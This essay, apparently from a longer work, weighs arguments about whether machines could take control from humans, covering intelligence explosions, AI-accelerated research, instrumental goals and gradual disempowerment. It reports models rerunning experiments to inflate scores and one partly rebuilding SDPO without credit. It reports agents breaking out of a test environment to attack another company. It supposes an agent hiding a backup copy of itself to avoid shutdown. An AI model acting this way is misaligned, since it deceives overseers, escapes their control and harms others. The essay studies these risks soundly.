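A system can also replace human judgment without being better at the task. Suppose a bank approves loans with a simple formula that no employee may overrule. The formula determines who gets a loan, even though an experienced loan officer would choose better. The bank's directors can drop the formula, so they are still in control as long as they would notice a problem and could still run the bank without it.

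### The argument from originality

One argument against replacement starts from the complaint that machines only recombine:

1. To be dominant, a kind of agent must produce new programs for new situations.
2. Machines only recombine what people have already written.
3. Recombination can't produce the new programs that dominance requires.
4. So humans will stay dominant.

Premise 1 is plausible for the most capable kind of agent, since a new disease or weapon can make old methods useless. It is doubtful as a requirement for control. Francisco Pizarro's soldiers conquered the Inca Empire with horses, steel and gunpowder, none of which Spaniards had invented, and with much help from smallpox and local allies. A machine that ran a company could also hire people to write the new programs it needed, as managers who can't program do now.

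Premises 2 and 3 are hard to defend together. If recombination includes arranging old instructions and techniques in new ways, machines may well do nothing else. But people's original programs are mostly recombinations too, so premise 3 is false. If recombination means reusing known algorithms, premise 3 is more plausible, but the algorithms of late 2026 contradict premise 2.

A more careful critic could say that machines are original only where something can check their work quickly, as a proof checker does. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment that gives this some support. They gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on AI processors and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. For comparison, they used SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that neither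 model had seen.

Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement by a generous count. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score, although they wrote in their own records that this inflated the result.

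Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. So the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The comparison is harsh, though, since SDPO is in the literature because it worked, and many human researchers spend months on ideas that fail. It would help to know how a typical research team would do with the same processors and no knowledge of SDPO. The comparison also covers only one task. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

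Even a permanent human advantage in originality would not keep humans in control. Machines that needed new ideas from people would have a reason to keep some inventive people around, but being needed would not put those people in charge.

### The argument from will

The second argument replaces originality with will:

1. To control what happens, an agent must want something of its own.
2. Machines have no will of their own.
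3. So machines can't take control from humans.

Anyone who accepts the enactive criticism of machine goals will accept premise 2, which may be right. Premise 1 is weaker. The trustees of an old charity may have to spend its money on a purpose that the founder chose two centuries ago and that none of them cares about, but they still control the money. Control depends on who makes the decisions and whether anyone else can reverse them.

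A machine without a will might still resist being switched off if that would stop it from finishing a task people gave it. So a defender can't rely on the lack of a will as a safeguard that would always let people take control back.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Both arguments allow that a machine might become as intelligent as a person in some respects. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that, for mathematical reasons, no machine could ever equal human intelligence as a whole. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length argument against an imminent AI catastrophe and chose the first edition of their book.

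Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons, which are premises 1 and 2 below. Their conclusion also needs premise 3:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets the model run inside a computer.
3. A machine could equal human intelligence only by running such a model.
4. So no machine can equal human intelligence.

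They contrast complex systems with logic systems. The National Association of Scholars' announcement of their talk, *Will Machines Rule the World?*, classes AI as a logic system, and human intelligence and much of the living world as complex systems. A pocket calculator is a logic system because its parts follow fixed rules and an engineer can write down everything it will do. In a complex system, the parts change, energy flows in from outside, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts, so equations that fit the system today may not fit it next year.

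On this view, machine learning doesn't avoid the problem. A system that learns from examples works well only if new cases statistically resemble those examples, and a complex system keeps producing cases that don't. Conversation is a favourite example of theirs, since each remark changes what would make sense next. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) that overcoming such barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

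Premise 2 is most convincing if modelling a system means predicting it. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day six months ahead, but simulations of the atmosphere produce storms that develop much as real ones do. A machine as intelligent as a person would not have to predict what any particular person was about to say, since people can't do that either.

Aeroplanes are a well-known counterexample to premise 3, since they fly without containing a model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that engineers had equations for lift, while nobody has equations for intelligence. That's true, but people trained language models without equations for conversation, and evolution produced the brain without a model of it.

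The argument then rests on the claim that a trained system can't cope with situations unlike its examples. Later results count against this claim. The first edition appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that five minutes is short, but they would probably find it harder to explain the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which contradicted the literature.

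Unlike Rice's theorem, the conclusion that no machine can equal human intelligence is unproven, because nobody has proved premises 2 and 3. Even if it were true, it would rule out machines that are more capable than people at everything, but not machines that are in control, such as the bank's formula, which can't hold a conversation.

### Good's argument and the conditions it needs

I. J. Good argued for the opposite conclusion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before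 2000. No one did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Good's definition guarantees that the machine can design better machines, since people can already do that. The explosion needs more:

- Someone has to build a machine that is good enough at designing machines to start the process.
- Each improvement has to speed up research by more than it adds to the difficulty of the next one.
- Experiments, chips and electricity must not hold everything up.
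- The people who own the computers have to let the process continue, or be unable to stop it.

A calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each improvement requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75. The total time never exceeds 48 months, so in theory there is an explosion within four years. If each improvement requires three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

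Waiting for experiments to run can also limit the process. Suppose a research project takes eight months of thinking and programming and four months of training runs. Infinitely fast researchers would still need four months, making the project only three times as fast. They might finish sooner if they chose better experiments and so needed fewer of them. An i-SCOOP article on a Google DeepMind report about superintelligence says growth could accelerate without limit, or level off when experiments and manufacturing can't keep up.

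Progress has also depended on more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. AI can help to select and clean data too, so this doesn't prevent Good's process, but a machine that excelled only at designing models would have missed the larger gain. These training runs were far smaller than those of leading models, for which the proportions may differ.

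Many people are paying for the process to continue. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on the subject.

The process doesn't have to happen within a single machine. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, with groups of agents and people achieving more together than any one model could.

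Good's argument doesn't need a machine with goals of its own either. A person could order the machine to design a better one, as people did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the argument does need new designs, so originality matters much more to it than it did to the bank's formula.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But a few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models, though he didn't say that the process runs without people (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Four of these models came out between 13 October and 18 November.

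Both statements could be true. If research problems keep getting harder, AI might be doing a lot of the work needed just to keep progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu has products to promote, and his remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the company's own report.

OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and people still set the research priorities. The amount of work also doesn't translate directly into progress. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in METR's *Notes* that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

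#### OpenAI's pretraining data

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any training by reward. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures so that companies could use them to agree on shared limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own projects. Until early 2026, the loss (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

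AI may have caused some of this, but the sudden drop in loss could also be ordinary human progress arriving all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of research. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. If gw is right, the loss should return to a slower decline once OpenAI has caught up, whereas the fast decline should continue if AI is responsible. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries about training, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

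Loss also leaves out much about a model's capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more training by reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same general point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Broader indices of capability did not rise faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long answer.

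#### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied mainly on a different METR study. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, presumably because 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

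They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

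The agreement between these methods means less than it seems to, because several use figures from Anthropic and the group's main evidence is one report. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published version, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that coding agents may not be the reason Anthropic's models started improving faster. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced training for long reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough then, so the second may just be the same technique arriving later at another company. Epoch AI, a research group,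 found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it checked, which supports the first half of this account. But the account doesn't rule out that agents caused the second speed-up, and METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist hadn't.

So AI is probably speeding up research at some companies, though by how much is very uncertain. Even a reliable figure of 1.7 would not show that Good's second condition holds, because progress could stay steady at the new rate. The speed-up would have to keep growing. Lifland and colleagues consider a version of their model in which it grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. This is the right kind of evidence, but the uncertainty in each number is about as large as the difference between them.

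### How control could pass without a will

Even if machines became more capable than people, they could still be working on tasks that people set. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such tasks would lead to further aims, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* (2014). These aims are called instrumental goals because a machine would pursue them to help it achieve something else. Staying switched on, getting more resources and keeping others from changing its task would help a machine with almost any long-term task, so a capable machine might pursue them whatever people had asked it to do.

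Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running at all times. If someone switches the agent off, it can't fix the next fault. A plan with a hidden backup copy of the agent would keep the site running more reliably than a plan without one. Nobody asked for the copy, and the agent doesn't need to fear death or enjoy power to make one. Samuel would have called making the copy a subsidiary intention.

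Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in 2021. For example, an agent might have to choose between being switched off, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is the better choice three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for decision problems in which one choice keeps more options open than another.

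This argument may not apply to real machines. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a model to accept being switched off. Many tasks also end too soon for instrumental goals to matter. For example, an agent that sorts one list gains nothing from a backup copy of itself. The argument is strongest for capable agents with long tasks and few restrictions, and companies are now trying to build such agents.

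Kahn reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. A lack of permission didn't stop the agents, but the breakout alone doesn't show whether they were pursuing power, a test score or something else. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that a takeover by AI was possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also collects the views of many sceptics.

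#### Gradual disempowerment

Machines could also gain control without breaking any rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work, that need disappears, and people may lose much of their influence.

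People could hand their decisions over to a machine voluntarily, one step at a time. Suppose a hospital's doctors find that patients do worse whenever they overrule its diagnostic program. After a few years the hospital stops letting them overrule it, then trains fewer doctors, and eventually has nobody who could judge whether the program was wrong. A competing hospital that kept its doctors in charge would cost more and cure fewer people. The program now makes the decisions, although its goal is still the one the hospital gave it.

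Kulveit and colleagues think the effects would reinforce one another. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to influence what voters think. Some governments with large oil revenues already depend little on their citizens' work, and many of them treat their citizens badly.

Norway is a counterexample, since it has both oil and a strong democracy. Retired people do little paid work but still have a great deal of political influence in many countries. So people can keep power after the economy stops needing their labour, at least if their institutions were strong beforehand and other people still have reasons to uphold them. It is much less clear whether this would hold if nobody's labour were needed, because no such society has existed.

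### Whether capability becomes power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the idea that machines will become more intelligent and then take over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. People's brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, but technology has given people far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor think technology can also keep people ahead of machines, and that a machine gets power mainly when people give it access and authority.

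Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about how intelligent a model is than about what people let it do. Engineers can limit an agent's permissions, monitor its actions, keep the ability to shut it down, and require approval for anything irreversible. None of these methods depends on the machine having good intentions. They also expect AI to spread through important parts of the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and regulators are cautious where safety matters. The hospital with the excellent diagnostic program fits their view if its doctors still make the decisions.

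This is a good reply to the assumption that the most capable agent must end up in control. It is weaker against the argument from instrumental goals, because an agent that is good at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too, and will often be able to find the weaknesses first. That may be right, but the defenders would be relying on machines whose work they can't fully check.

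Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about what people will choose. They expect companies to have good reasons to keep control, and they point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has outlasted less careful rivals such as Cruise. But a crash is easy to notice, and the public can punish the company responsible. If a hospital slowly loses the ability to question its program while its patients do better every year, neither patients nor regulators have an obvious reason to object.
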